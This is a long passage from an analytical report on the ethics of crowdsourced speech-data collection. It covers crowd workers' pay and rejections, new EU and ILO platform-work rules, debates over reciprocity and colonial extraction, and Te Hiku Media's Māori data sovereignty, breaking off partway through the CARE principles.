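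The Kenyan speech project paid $16 per validated hour. If the ratios from its pilots held, a speaker recorded for 2.3 to 2.9 hours to earn that sum, or about $5.60 to $7 per hour of recording. Pauses between clips, failed uploads and rejected clips would reduce the hourly rate further. The rate is still well above the hourly figure from Egypt, although the two countries' costs and the work itself differ.

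### Why workers find it hard to object

On an open marketplace, the requester alone usually decides whether work is acceptable, and low pay is harder to challenge because workers can't negotiate or appeal. Some of the requesters Rothschild and colleagues interviewed used known answers and majority votes to check work, but also looked for suspicious click patterns or relied on a feeling that the work was wrong. One team rejected people who finished much faster than its own trials had suggested. That catches cheats, but it may also reject someone who has become faster than the requester after drawing thousands of boxes around objects.

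A rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate, which other requesters use as a filter. The requesters interviewed set the minimum at 95%, 98% or 99%. If a new worker has submitted 100 tasks and one requester rejects five, the worker's approval rate is 95%. The worker then needs another 150 approvals in a row to reach 98%, or 400 to reach 99%. Such workers may have to accept tasks that pay extremely little to repair their record, even if the rejections were mistaken or dishonest. Some requesters have rejected legitimate work in bulk and kept it, and workers have campaigned for Amazon to stop the practice.

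Contractor status leaves crowd workers with little legal protection. In the United States, *CrowdWorkSheets* explains, it excludes them from minimum-wage law. It also weakens requesters' incentive to organise the work well. An employer normally has to pay staff while they wait, but a requester who pays contractors only for accepted tasks loses no money when they spend 20 minutes searching for tasks or misread a confusing instruction.

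Unclear evaluation makes it hard for workers to improve or to dispute their evaluations. In the US survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they had inadequate training. More than half of those given an expected time per task felt it was often too short to do the work accurately.

In language tasks, a vague standard can also penalise legitimate variation. Some requesters in the interview study accepted only "native" English speakers, and one tried to guess writers' ethnic background from their phrasing. A speaker of a minority dialect could be outvoted even when they describe their own usage correctly.

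Workers can also lose access to a platform. The Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research conditions in their own workplaces, has published reports by 19 workers from countries including Kenya, Venezuela, Syria and Germany. One describes how the platform Remotasks closed thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024. Another examines Mechanical Turk's practice of paying some workers in Amazon gift cards, which they could spend only at Amazon. These reports concern data work in general. They are good evidence of these practices and their effects on workers, but not of how many workers experienced them.

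Contributors rarely receive public credit for the work either. Requesters on sites like Mechanical Turk know almost nothing about the people they hire, and the requesters Rothschild interviewed tended to ask who a worker was only when the data disappointed them. Non-disclosure agreements can also stop workers from speaking about their jobs. According to Koebler, Kenya's Data Labelers Association is campaigning for better pay and against these agreements. Naming every contributor wouldn't always be right, because some people want privacy, and the Bangla medical dataset contains no personal information about its doctors. A project could ask contributors whether they want to be named.

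### Flexibility, local wages and ties among workers

Many workers nonetheless value these jobs. Williams and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 16 Latin American and Caribbean countries who used the platform Toloka. They took pride in the work, had their families' support and saw it as a step towards financial independence, but they also felt isolated from other workers. The survey covered general data work on one platform, and because it included only current users, it missed people who had left because they disliked the work.

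*The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (Gray, Ali and colleagues, 2016) gives examples of what flexibility can mean. The study covered four platforms, using 1,364 completed surveys from India and the United States and 118 interviews in India. One woman had left an outsourcing job because working from home spared her a tiring commute. A student named Joseph worked on Mechanical Turk because it left him free to accept paid jobs as a musician. He earned about $330 a month and used the money to support his father's shop and to buy his mother a washing machine.

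Critics can accept all of this and still object to the pay. If platform work beats the local alternatives, a worker may be better off with it, and closing the platform could do harm. But a bad local economy can make almost any offer attractive, so a worker can be better off even if the requester isn't paying a fair share of what the work is worth.

The sociologist Julián Posada's book *Platform Extractivism* (2026) is about this problem. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, that he chose Venezuela after a colleague noticed how much traffic data-work sites received from there. He did the research remotely, starting in 2020, during the pandemic and the country's economic collapse, and argues that platforms profit from such crises. He studies data work in general, and Venezuela is an unusually severe case, so his findings don't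 establish that workers elsewhere have equally few choices.

The workers in Gray and colleagues' study were also less isolated than the platforms' design suggests. They helped one another open accounts, recommended reliable requesters and explained unfamiliar tasks. One man, Fareed, belonged to a group who alerted one another to good tasks with missed calls, hanging up before the call connected so that they weren't charged.

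To measure how widely people shared tasks, the researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers 25 cents to mark their location on a map and say how they had found the task. Of 4,856 responses, 41.3% were from workers who found it through online forums and 36% from workers who found it by searching the site. The task took less than a minute, so the pay was unusually good, and workers may have been more eager to pass it on than an ordinary task.

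These ties weaken the claim that platform workers are simply strangers to one another. They are much weaker evidence about relations between workers and requesters, which matter more to the argument about reciprocity. Workers also did, without pay, jobs that a conventional employer would do, such as training newcomers and processing payments. Time spent on forums to find work should be counted when calculating the effective hourly wage. Some of the help also cost money. Joseph couldn't register because his identity papers showed an old address, so he used another man's account and paid that man 20% of what he earned. If Amazon had closed the account, Joseph would have had little basis for complaint.

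### What new labour laws offer

Two new sets of rules address platform work directly. The first is the European Union's Platform Work Directive, which governments adopted in 2024 and had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that 23 of the 27 member states missed the deadline. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed laws by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The fourth country appears to be Lithuania, based on Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

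The directive's most important rule presumes that a person is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, as Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) explains. The platform then has to prove otherwise. An employee can claim the minimum wage, where the country has one, and other protections.

It isn't clear how often this would help someone paid per microtask. A marketplace could point out that workers choose their own tasks and hours. A worker could reply that the platform controls access through ratings, sets time limits and can close accounts. Courts will have to decide which facts matter most, and they may decide differently for an open marketplace than for a company that schedules annotators' shifts.

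Workers who remain self-employed may still benefit from the directive's other rules. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect working conditions. These rules apply only to work done inside the EU, so they don't cover someone recording Swahili sentences in Nairobi for a company in Paris.

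The second set of rules could apply to that speaker. In June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted Convention 193, a treaty on platform work, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the treaty covers online tasks such as data labelling, and the United States voted against it.

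The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) applies to paid work that a platform organises or facilitates using automated decision-making systems, whether the worker is employed or self-employed. It does not cover unpaid volunteers for Common Voice. The vendors that recruit speakers for large companies could count as intermediaries, whose responsibilities each country would have to define. A research team that pays speakers through its own simple app may be running a "digital labour platform", depending on how much of the decision-making is automated.

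Convention 193 does less for pay than its broad scope suggests. Governments must ensure that employees receive at least the minimum wage, but for self-employed workers they need only "give consideration" to doing so. A government could therefore consider a minimum for self-employed workers, decide against it and still comply. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, still calls this a clear step forward because it brings self-employed people's pay into wage policy. His reading is one of the more hopeful ones, and he assisted the workers' side during the negotiations.

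The rule on unpaid work has a similar gap. Workers can ask for a review, with human involvement, when an automated system withholds "any amount due" to them. That right could help when software rejects a recording because of background noise, but it is less likely to help when a human requester listens to the clip and rejects it. A platform could also argue that its contract makes no payment due for rejected work, as Mechanical Turk's did. The worker might still have a claim under another article, which calls for easy access to fair and effective dispute resolution.

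The treaty does not bind any country yet. It takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, and only in countries that have ratified it. Eurofound (2026), the EU's agency for research on working conditions, also notes that the treaty doesn't prohibit self-employment. Governments may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers. Negotiators ran out of time to finish the more detailed guidance meant to accompany the treaty.

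Enforcement across borders will be especially difficult for microtasks. Under the treaty, the law of the country where the work is done should "preferably" apply, but the treaty allows for exceptions and for the terms of the contract. De Stefano argues that a clause sending workers to a distant court shouldn't stand if it leaves them without a practical remedy. A speaker who has lost $5 on rejected recordings can't afford to test that argument in a foreign court, so a cheap local complaints process may help more than a right enforceable only by lawsuit.

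## Why is platform work said to lack reciprocity, and does the argument hold?

Some critics say that the way requesters collect speech on platforms lacks reciprocity, because requesters and speakers have nothing more to do with each other once the payment arrives. These critics would still object if the speaker in Nairobi could recover the $5 within a week and every platform paid a decent effective hourly wage.

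In two sentences of the introduction to *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English*, Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues (2025) argue that projects building language datasets often reduce participation to "crowdsourced platform work". They write that such projects fail to create reciprocal relationships and may continue a colonial history of exploitation by universities, states and corporations. The rest of the paper concerns a partnership between Google and the University of Western Australia, so the claim about platforms depends on the three works they cite for it.

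### Where the claim comes from

In *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), Sloane, Moss and colleagues discuss machine learning (software that learns from examples) in general. They warn of participation-washing, in which an organisation presents ordinary labour or a token consultation as real participation. They also distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice.

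Participation as work covers anyone whose effort improves a system. It includes the Mechanical Turk workers who labelled photographs for ImageNet, a large collection for training image software, and internet users who never learn that their clicks serve a similar purpose. In participation as consultation, a developer holds a workshop or two, collects opinions and may then ignore them. Participation as justice is a long partnership with frequent contact that tries to change the conditions that lead to harm and gives people some means of redress.

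A health charity building a telephone line for a clinic could involve speakers in any of these ways. People it pays to read sentences aloud participate as workers. Inviting a dozen of them to spend an afternoon discussing what the line should offer is consultation. To meet the standard of justice, the charity would have to keep working with speakers for years and include them in decisions such as whether to run the line at all and how to handle errors in interpreting what callers say.

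Sloane and colleagues want developers to acknowledge platform work as participation, because doing so draws attention to what developers owe the people involved, starting with consent, a way to opt out and fair pay. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) argue nearly the opposite in *Power to the People?*, saying that participation should not be confused with labour. A company can advertise a badly paid job as inclusion if it counts its workers as participants, but it may overlook its obligations to them if it doesn't.

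The second work behind the claim, *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), reports interviews with 18 people who bring outsiders into machine-learning projects, called participation brokers. Brokers often ended up fitting participants into a process that engineers had already designed. During labelling, for example, some participants wanted to discuss the problems they faced and became frustrated when the conversation narrowed to data formats. Cooper and Zafiroglu would like brokers to build relationships with participants instead, by teaching them how the software works, learning about their circumstances and arguing for their interests over time.

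The brokers worked on projects that other researchers admired for being collaborative. Only three of the 18 interviews concerned a project whose main product was a dataset. The study therefore shows that reciprocity is difficult even for people who are trying to achieve it, but it provides little evidence about requesters on platforms, who usually aren't trying to achieve it.

Hutchinson and colleagues cite Markl's *Mind the data gap(s)* (2022) for the colonial history, though Markl relies on earlier writers for it. Markl is concerned that when a company or public institution holds recordings of a community's voices, the community may no longer own them or even have access to them. Markl proposes considering the affected communities, and ideally involving them directly, before collecting anything. Markl uses the English part of Common Voice, one of the paper's two main examples, to show how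 to look for missing voices, not to examine how Mozilla treats its volunteers.

So none of the three works contains a study of how requesters and contributors relate to each other on a language platform. The claim may still be right, but it is the conclusion of an argument, not a finding. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On a platform, contact between requester and contributor is brief and anonymous, and the requester can easily replace any contributor.
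2. Reciprocity requires continuing obligations, benefits that return to contributors or their community, and some shared control.
3. Platforms therefore don't produce reciprocity.
4. Where outsiders have exploited a community, it is wrong to collect its language without reciprocity.

### Brief contact with replaceable people

The description of contact fits open marketplaces well. Majority voting treats workers as interchangeable, and requesters seldom ask who the workers are. The description can also fit projects that recruit through vendors. The large Indian speech project's 15-minute cap left little time to get to know any speaker.

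Other projects, including the one in Puno, have used the internet differently. Birhane and colleagues describe Masakhane, a network of more than 400 people in over 20 countries who organised online to work on machine translation for African languages. Members voted on meeting agendas and moved between roles, so someone who supplied sentences could also help build or evaluate a translation system. Although they were spread across Africa and beyond, and much of their data was crowdsourced, they had a continuing relationship and a say in the work. Websites make brief, anonymous contact easy but don't require it; it results from how a requester organises a job.

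The argument also tends to conflate a relationship with individual speakers and a relationship with their community. A requester that needs 500 voices can't maintain a friendship with every speaker, but it could collect 15 minutes of speech from each and still have lasting obligations to an association of speakers, such as reporting every year on who has used the recordings. A cap on individual contributions therefore doesn't rule out reciprocity with a community.

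Avoiding platforms is not enough to create reciprocity, either. Most of the projects Cooper and Zafiroglu studied began with the brokers, who decided who took part and in what. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that Google set the technical goal of their own partnership, which prevented Indigenous people from fully controlling it. Brief contact reasonably suggests a lack of reciprocity when a requester only posts tasks, but it doesn't show that platforms are the cause, since in-person projects can have some of the same faults.

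### What counts as reciprocity

Whether a platform can be reciprocal depends on the definition of reciprocity. Birhane and colleagues suggest assessing a project on several separate points, including its reciprocity, its duration and how much power it gives participants. In discussing one case, they connect reciprocity with "a fair or proportionate return" for the value of taking part. If reciprocity means only that, a requester could achieve it with a single generous payment.

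A proportionate payment is hard to define, though. Suppose 500 people record a dataset worth $100,000 to a company. An equal share would be $200 each. But if one speaker had not taken part, the software would have worked almost as well, and the company might have lost only $5. A company bargaining with each speaker separately has reason to offer about $5, while all 500 bargaining together could refuse to supply the dataset and ask for much more. This gives critics a good reason to care about collective relationships even if people want only money from them.

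The stricter definition of reciprocity requires continuing obligations. Platform work with a one-time payment almost automatically fails to meet it, because the exchange ends once the worker is paid. The argument is then valid, but it is little help in judging whether anyone is worse off.

There is a reason to use the stricter definition in some places. *It's how you do things that matters* (Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson, 2024) compared three sets of principles on Indigenous data, one international, one Australian and one Māori, and found shared concerns for respect, long-term relationships, shared control and a fair distribution of benefits. Anyone working with the communities that support these principles has to take the demand for more than payment seriously, because it doesn't come only from academics. The principles are weaker evidence of what a Kenyan student recording Swahili would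 ask for, and weaker still for an American who labels English product reviews.

### When a one-off exchange does wrong

People usually buy and sell things without forming a relationship or wronging anyone, so critics need to explain why recording a language is different. Their explanation is mainly historical. In Australia, as Hutchinson and colleagues recount, governments took Aboriginal children from their families, and pupils were made to speak English and forbidden to use their own languages. Suppose a company now pays a speaker of one of the surviving languages a small fee, then keeps the recordings and all the later profit. The company benefits from something the speaker's family preserved despite being punished for it, and outsiders again decide what happens to the language.

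The company could answer that it took no part in those policies and paid what it promised. That is a fair response to being blamed for the past, but it is less convincing against the complaint that the company is continuing a pattern critics call extractive collection, in which control and most of the benefit go elsewhere.

Another argument is that a language belongs to a community, so a wage can settle what the requester owes one speaker for their time but not what it owes everyone else. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has kept control of its recordings partly on such grounds. The argument's strength depends on what people record. It is weak for a sentence like "The nurse will open the clinic at nine", which reveals nothing that a neighbour might want to protect. It is stronger for a story that only certain families may tell, because one member of the community can't sell the rights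 to it on behalf of the rest.

The historical argument therefore covers only part of platform work. An American who labels product reviews may have a strong complaint about pay but can't easily complain of colonial exploitation. When Kenyan researchers collect Kenyan languages, both sides share a history of colonisation, and it is less obvious who would be continuing the exploitation. Hutchinson and colleagues write that platform projects "risk" perpetuating colonial histories, a claim much easier to defend than that all of them do.

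### What the interviews can support

Apart from conceptual analysis, the main evidence for the importance of relationships comes from two sets of interviews. Cooper and Zafiroglu found their 18 brokers by writing to researchers who had presented at a 2020 workshop on participatory machine learning and asking them to suggest others. Half of the interviews concerned projects in the United States. The sample leaned towards people who already believed in participation, and they point out that they didn't interview any participants. A broker may sincerely describe a partnership as equal when the participants would describe it differently.

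For *It's how you do things that matters*, Cooper and colleagues interviewed 17 researchers who worked on language technology in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities. All of them said that projects should start from a community's need, that outsiders can recognise such needs only through long-term relationships, and that researchers must explain the mutual benefits at the outset. Most thought that a project should have an end date but that personal relationships continue beyond it.

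This agreement among people with practical experience deserves some weight. But 12 of the 17 people interviewed were not Indigenous, five were Aboriginal and none was a Torres Strait Islander, and the interviewers already knew the first people approached. Researchers who have spent years building relationships also have a motive to believe the effort was necessary.

The two studies are not independent of each other or of the claim they seem to support. Ned Cooper was an author of both, and of the 2025 paper that criticises platform work, and the interviews took place over much the same months. A fairly small circle of researchers, most of them based in Australia, therefore produced much of the evidence, though this is no reason to distrust what the interviewees said.

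None of these sources compares platform projects with relational ones. A useful study would compare two collections in the same language with the same hourly pay, one run through a marketplace and the other through a lasting partnership. Perhaps a year later, researchers would ask contributors to each what they had gained, whether they knew what had happened to their recordings and whether they would take part again. The interviews support the view that relationships matter to people who run community projects, but without a comparison like this, they can't show how much contributors lose when there is no relationship.

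### Is collecting the data the wrong aim?

*Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (Bird, 2020) starts from a similar concern. Steven Bird is a computer scientist and linguist who spent decades building tools to record endangered languages, and he includes his own work in the criticism. He finds it hard to imagine how researchers could meet the ethical requirements of respect, reciprocity and equity without first building relationships with local people. He also argues that treating an Indigenous language as data alienates its speakers, and that after 25 years there was little evidence that documenting languages had done much to save them.

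He gives the example of a speech scientist who asked a linguist for recordings in an unnamed language, along with translations. The linguist also had transcriptions and a dictionary, but the scientist didn't want them, because the software being tested had to work without such knowledge. The recordings were useful only because the language was treated as if nobody understood it, so the scientist didn't need to speak to anyone who did.

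Bird goes further in *Must NLP be Extractive?* (2024), which divides the world's languages into about 500 institutional languages, which have standard spelling and a place in schools and offices, and about 6,500 oral vernaculars, which people use mainly for speaking among themselves. Bird argues that speakers of an oral vernacular have little need for speech recognition or machine translation in it, because they use a contact language to search for information and deal with outsiders. The contact language is often a local variety of English or another institutional language. He concludes that developers should improve these technologies for contact languages in all their local varieties, and approach the vernaculars differently.

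If Bird is right, paying more or building a closer relationship won't fix a large-scale collection of an oral vernacular, because the collection's purpose is mistaken. He also predicts that software trained on small, inconsistent collections will work badly, and that companies will respond by asking minority communities for still more data.

Bird describes an alternative that took place in Kabulwarnamyo, a settlement of about 50 people in northern Australia. Residents already showed newcomers around, to keep them safe and away from sacred places. Bird asked eight people to give him the tour in Kunwinjku, the local language, and recorded them at the same 18 stops. At each stop, they taught him what they thought a visitor should know. He paid them the standard rate for cultural work, and a senior elder approved the route in advance. The eight recordings total 1 hour and 41 minutes.

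Bird keeps the recordings private for use in the community. They make full sense only to someone standing at the right stop, preferably with a local person to ask, so they encourage contact between people and would be of little use to a company training a speech recogniser. He reports that everyone was eager to take part and that one man asked to do his tour again. This is encouraging, but it is Bird's own account of people he had known for years, and he didn't test whether the recordings helped later visitors learn more.

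The category of 6,500 oral vernaculars probably groups languages in very different situations. It may suit Kunwinjku, with about 2,000 speakers, better than a language with millions of speakers, a radio station and many people who send messages in it. Bird's prediction about small collections also needs some qualification, because Meta's collection of about ten hours per language roughly halved the character error rate in languages that its other data didn't cover. However, the software still made more than one error for every five characters.

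### A microtask that made no sense

Bird's doubts about collecting data draw partly on a failed experiment. *Learning From Failure* (Le Ferrand, Bird and Besacier, 2022) describes an attempt to speed up transcription in Kunwok, the group of dialects that includes Kunwinjku. Software marked where a word probably occurred in a recording, and a speaker used an app to check the match. The speaker pressed one button to hear the word and another to hear a short phrase, then gave a thumbs up if the phrase contained the word or a thumbs down if it didn't. This is a typical microtask, and the researchers expected it to be easier than writing.

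Three people in the town of Gunbalanya and three in Manmoyi, a remote community, tried the app. Only one of the six understood the task immediately. Others translated what they heard, explained it or told the story it came from. One man thought the researchers were testing his memory. Another treated the word and the phrase as parts of a single account, and seemed to choose thumbs up or down based on how easily he could connect them.

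Even the man who understood the task ran into a problem. In one example, the app played a word meaning "we follow it" and then a phrase meaning "we followed the road", in which the verb differs only in tense. A speaker could reasonably answer yes or no, and the researchers hadn't decided which they wanted. They also had trouble explaining the task in Kunwok, because they lacked words for "word" and "sentence".

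Some of the confusion came from the app, which had two play buttons and played the next word automatically, so the sound seemed to be a response to the previous answer. The software's guesses were also poor in Manmoyi, where only about 10% of the phrases contained the word, compared with 57% in Gunbalanya. Since people behaved similarly in both places, Le Ferrand and colleagues doubt that inaccurate guesses were the main cause. They think the biggest flaw was that the task served the researchers' goals and ignored what participants wanted from language work, which was mostly to teach newcomers and pass on knowledge. In *Fashioning Local Designs from Generic Speech Technologies in an Australian Aboriginal Community*, also published in 2022, Le Ferrand, Bird and Besacier report a similar gap between what they observed in northern Australia and the reasons researchers give for such projects.

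The trials did not test platform work, because the researchers recruited people through an art centre and a ranger organisation, sat beside them and paid them the regular local rate for language work. With only six participants, it is also impossible to separate the effects of a confusing app and a mismatch in aims. But the microtask failed even though the participants had fair pay and personal contact. On a platform, a requester would have received only the thumbs up and thumbs down, and could easily have concluded that the workers were careless.

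### Wages, meetings and unpaid time

Some contributors may want only a fair wage. Regular meetings with a requester would have taken up the time of Joseph, the student who valued Mechanical Turk for its flexibility. Even Hutchinson and colleagues count fairly paid data work as a possible benefit to Indigenous people in Australia, whose median income is about 23% lower than other Australians'.

Critics can answer that people with few choices learn to expect little. That may be true, but it supports better pay and more choice at least as strongly as it supports a lasting relationship. The case for a relationship is stronger when a requester needs something that an individual can't sell alone, such as a community's consent to record its stories. For ordinary sentences, the contributor's preference should count for a great deal. The interview studies don't show how often contributors would prefer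 a relationship, because the interviewers didn't ask.

A relationship can also hide unpaid work. Suppose a speaker earns $20 for an hour of recording and also attends two unpaid 90-minute planning meetings. The speaker has then worked four hours for an effective wage of $5 an hour. A stranger on a platform who earned $8 an hour, counting all waiting time and rejected work, would be better paid. Participation-washing is also more of a danger in a partnership, since few requesters pretend that a worker on an open marketplace is a partner.

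The obvious remedy is to pay people for attending the meetings, which fits the call by Sloane and colleagues to recognise participation as work. But payment doesn't help people who have no spare time. Hutchinson and colleagues were wary of forcing control on community partners, who are often short of resources and already overburdened. A community that would have to review every prompt, sit on committees and answer researchers' emails may reasonably prefer a simple contract with a few firm conditions.

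### Who speaks for the speakers?

Sharing control with a community requires someone to act for it, and speakers may disagree about who that should be. Bird warns that no community speaks with a single voice and that outsiders can unwittingly take the side of a particular clan or gatekeeper. Cooper and colleagues recommend working through representative bodies, which already have local relationships and can negotiate with researchers on more equal terms than one person could. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't cover cases where many speakers don't feel that the body represents them.

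Birhane and colleagues give a historical reason for caution. In the 1920s, British administrators in tropical Africa governed through local chiefs, using the chiefs' authority to make people obey colonial rules. The administration appeared to include local people but kept its power. A company that gets one leader's signature and then calls its project community-approved would be doing something similar on a smaller scale.

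An open platform has the advantage that a young woman whom local leaders never consult can record her own way of speaking without their permission. But if a community has decided not to share its language, a requester can also use the platform to pay whichever members are willing. In-person participation leaves people out too, and Birhane and colleagues point out that they are typically the worst-off, including people with low literacy and people without the time or connections to find out about an opportunity.

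If collecting data fairly is so difficult, researchers could decide not to collect it. Markl argues that refusing is sometimes the best choice, and cites US prisons that use speech recognition to monitor prisoners' calls to family, friends and lawyers. Software that recognizes more accents would make this monitoring more effective, so including more speakers in a dataset could harm them.

Refusal also has disadvantages. Banks and government services use automated telephone systems, and people whose speech the software doesn't recognise have more trouble reaching them. Bird would reduce that problem by improving technology for contact languages. According to Hutchinson and colleagues, about 80% of First Nations people in Australia speak Aboriginal English, so this could help many of them. It would not help people who speak only the local language when they ring a clinic.

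Bird himself thought in 2020 that it would be counterproductive for technologists to lose interest in Indigenous languages because the work is hard. Researchers who refused the work on principle would also be deciding for the speakers, as a company does when it collects without asking. The speakers might well agree to record sentences for the clinic and refuse to record their stories, but a researcher would have to ask them to find out.

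## What happens when a community keeps control of its recordings?

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, collected hundreds of hours of speech from volunteers and still decides who may use the recordings. The station belongs to five local tribes and dates from 1990. According to Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), the station's staff taped community meetings as well as radio programmes, and the archive came to include recordings of many elders who had grown up speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language.

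Such speakers had become rare. Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) reports that an 1867 law required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and that some schools beat pupils for speaking te reo. After many Māori moved to the cities, the share who spoke the language fell from 90% to 12% within a generation.

### From a radio archive to speech recognition

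Peter-Lucas Jones, who runs the station, and Keoni Mahelona, its chief technology officer, wanted to put the archive online because 84% of the tribes' members lived outside the region, and the tribes agreed. YouTube would have been easier, but Google's terms let the company make new works from whatever people upload, which could include training its own software. So Te Hiku built its own site, which opened in 2014.

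Two years later, Jones began a project to interview speakers in their nineties. He wanted learners to see a transcript beside each interview and look up unfamiliar expressions, but few people knew te reo well enough to type what the elders said, so Mahelona turned to ASR. Local people had therefore chosen the software's purpose before anyone collected data for it, which wasn't true of the Kunwok microtask.

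The station still needed transcribed speech to train the software, but few people could transcribe it. Many learners could read a sentence aloud long before they could write down an elder's speech, so Te Hiku decided to collect recordings of people reading aloud. The Northern Advocate reported that an early Facebook appeal brought in 400 users within days but only an hour of recordings. Mahelona thought he needed about 200 hours.

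The large response came in 2018, when the team held a competition. It contacted every Māori group it could find, including performing arts troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that recorded the most. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, totaling 310 hours. One teacher, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases. She remembered Te Hiku promising to act as *kaitiaki*, or guardians: "We look after it, but you still own your audio."

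The prize came to $2 per person, or about $16 per hour of audio, and only one group could win it, so few people can have taken part just for the money. But a prize can also motivate people through rivalry, and a canoe team that wants to beat another may record for hours without caring much about the cash. Te Hiku offered the prize and the promise of guardianship at the same time, to people who already knew the station and wanted the language to survive. To separate these effects, it would have had to offer the prize to some groups and not to others. The campaign is good evidence that a trusted local organisation can collect speech very quickly, but it does not show that trust would have been enough without a competition.

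### When a lower error rate was not enough

Te Hiku used the recordings to adapt an open-source model from Mozilla, and its first recogniser reached a reported accuracy of 86%. If that means 86% of words were right, the word error rate (WER) was roughly 14%. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024), a later Te Hiku paper, reports that WER fell from 27% to 10% over several versions. The 86% probably comes from a different test, so it can't be compared directly with these figures. Training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours over those versions, but the team also changed the type of model, so the improvement isn't due to data alone.

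The same paper describes what control meant in daily work. In the far north, native speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", saying *hakarongo* for the word spelled *whakarongo*, "to listen". Earlier versions of the recogniser had handled this correctly. A new version had a better word error rate, but it sometimes turned *whakamua*, "forward", into *haka mua*, which is gibberish.

Te Hiku's language specialists refused to release it because the "wh" error made the software worse at understanding the people the station serves. They were willing to accept another new fault, a confusion between the short words *ko* and *kua*, because either word could give a grammatical sentence. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English speech had caused the "wh" error by strengthening the link between the sound "h" and the letter "h". They added about 90 hours of recordings with more regional variation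 and more than 500 hours of artificially mixed English and Māori speech. This fixed the error and further improved the WER.

An outside company could have hired Māori specialists and made the same decision, but it would have had less reason to, because the error affected one region and the average score had improved. Te Hiku's own staff wrote the account, and nobody has compared their recogniser with one that an outsider built from the same recordings.

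This independence was expensive. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) put the funding behind Te Hiku's work at $15 million. Māori is also one of the larger Indigenous languages, with official status and a national network of tribal radio stations. A language with a few hundred speakers and no broadcaster couldn't easily copy Te Hiku's approach.

### Lionbridge offers to pay

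1News' *Free te reo language software developer upset about multinational's forays* (August 2018) reported that Lionbridge, a multinational translation company, wanted to pay Māori speakers to help develop speech recognition. Jones objected that American companies were translating apps into Indigenous languages to "sell that back". Mahelona called it "the icing on the cake of colonisation". Lionbridge replied that technology often left out minority languages, that its work would help te reo, and that it was completely opposed to cultural appropriation.

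1News didn't give the rate of pay, and neither man is quoted as complaining about it. A higher rate would have helped anyone who took the work, but Lionbridge would still have held the recordings, and Māori might still have had to buy the products made from them. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes a similar request from a US translation company it doesn't name. Te Hiku's team saw that request as "indigenous data theft". Calling it theft when willing speakers are paid for their time makes sense only if they are selling something that belongs partly to other people, and the disagreement is about whether they are.

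Lionbridge was trying to hire individuals, but the objections came from the heads of an organisation. 1News didn't report how many speakers accepted the work or turned it down, so the episode doesn't show that Māori speakers generally refused. Some may have been glad to earn money from a language their grandparents were punished for speaking at school.

Te Hiku also had an interest in the outcome. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, Karaitiana Taiuru, who writes about Māori data, pointed out that the station was competing with a richer company for the right to digitise the same language, and called this a conflict of interest. Taiuru had published a definition of digital colonisation in 2015. He thought only one of its ten criteria could apply to Lionbridge, and that it could apply to Te Hiku too. That criterion concerns people who digitise Indigenous material without explaining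 the risks, including the loss of intellectual property.

Taiuru praised Te Hiku's work and thought both organisations were helping the language. He mainly argued that te reo is an official language that campaigners had fought to have taught and used everywhere, and that no single tribe owns it. He asked how anyone could colonise a public language. His post isn't entirely consistent, because it opens by saying that Māori voice recognition is colonisation no matter who builds it, but later says that nobody can colonise te reo or its data.

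Te Hiku could be right to object to Lionbridge and also benefit from keeping it out. Principle and self-interest are hard to separate in the station's rules as well. Māori developers may use its language tools for free, which suggests that it isn't simply guarding a monopoly. But Kukutai (2024) notes in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that anyone using its online speech tools must agree not to build a collection of Māori language data with them. That clause stops a foreign company from copying the work, and on a plain reading it would also stop a Māori competitor.

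### Data sovereignty and the CARE principles

Jones and Mahelona describe their aim as data sovereignty, meaning that a people or community governs data about or from it. States use the term to mean that their laws should apply to data within their borders. Indigenous peoples add that their customs and institutions should govern data as well. They often cite Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which recognises their right to control and protect their cultural heritage, including oral traditions.

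For Māori, the idea of controlling their own data is older than computers. Tahu Kukutai, a founder of the Māori data sovereignty network, told Pulitzer Center that early colonial censuses counted the tribes after a series of wars so that the British could track how well assimilation was working. More accurate counts would only have given the British better information for their own plans.

The best-known international statement of these ideas is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. They were a response to the FAIR principles, a standard for scientific data that tells researchers to make it findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet all four conditions and be of no use to the people it came from. The letters of CARE stand for:

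- Collective benefit: the people whose data it is should gain from its use. If a charity collects speech for a clinic's telephone line, the line should work for those speakers.
- Authority to control: those people decide who uses the data and for what. They might allow the clinic line and refuse a company that sells voice surveillance.
- Responsibility: whoever uses the data has to show how the use supports the community, for instance by training local people to maintain the software.
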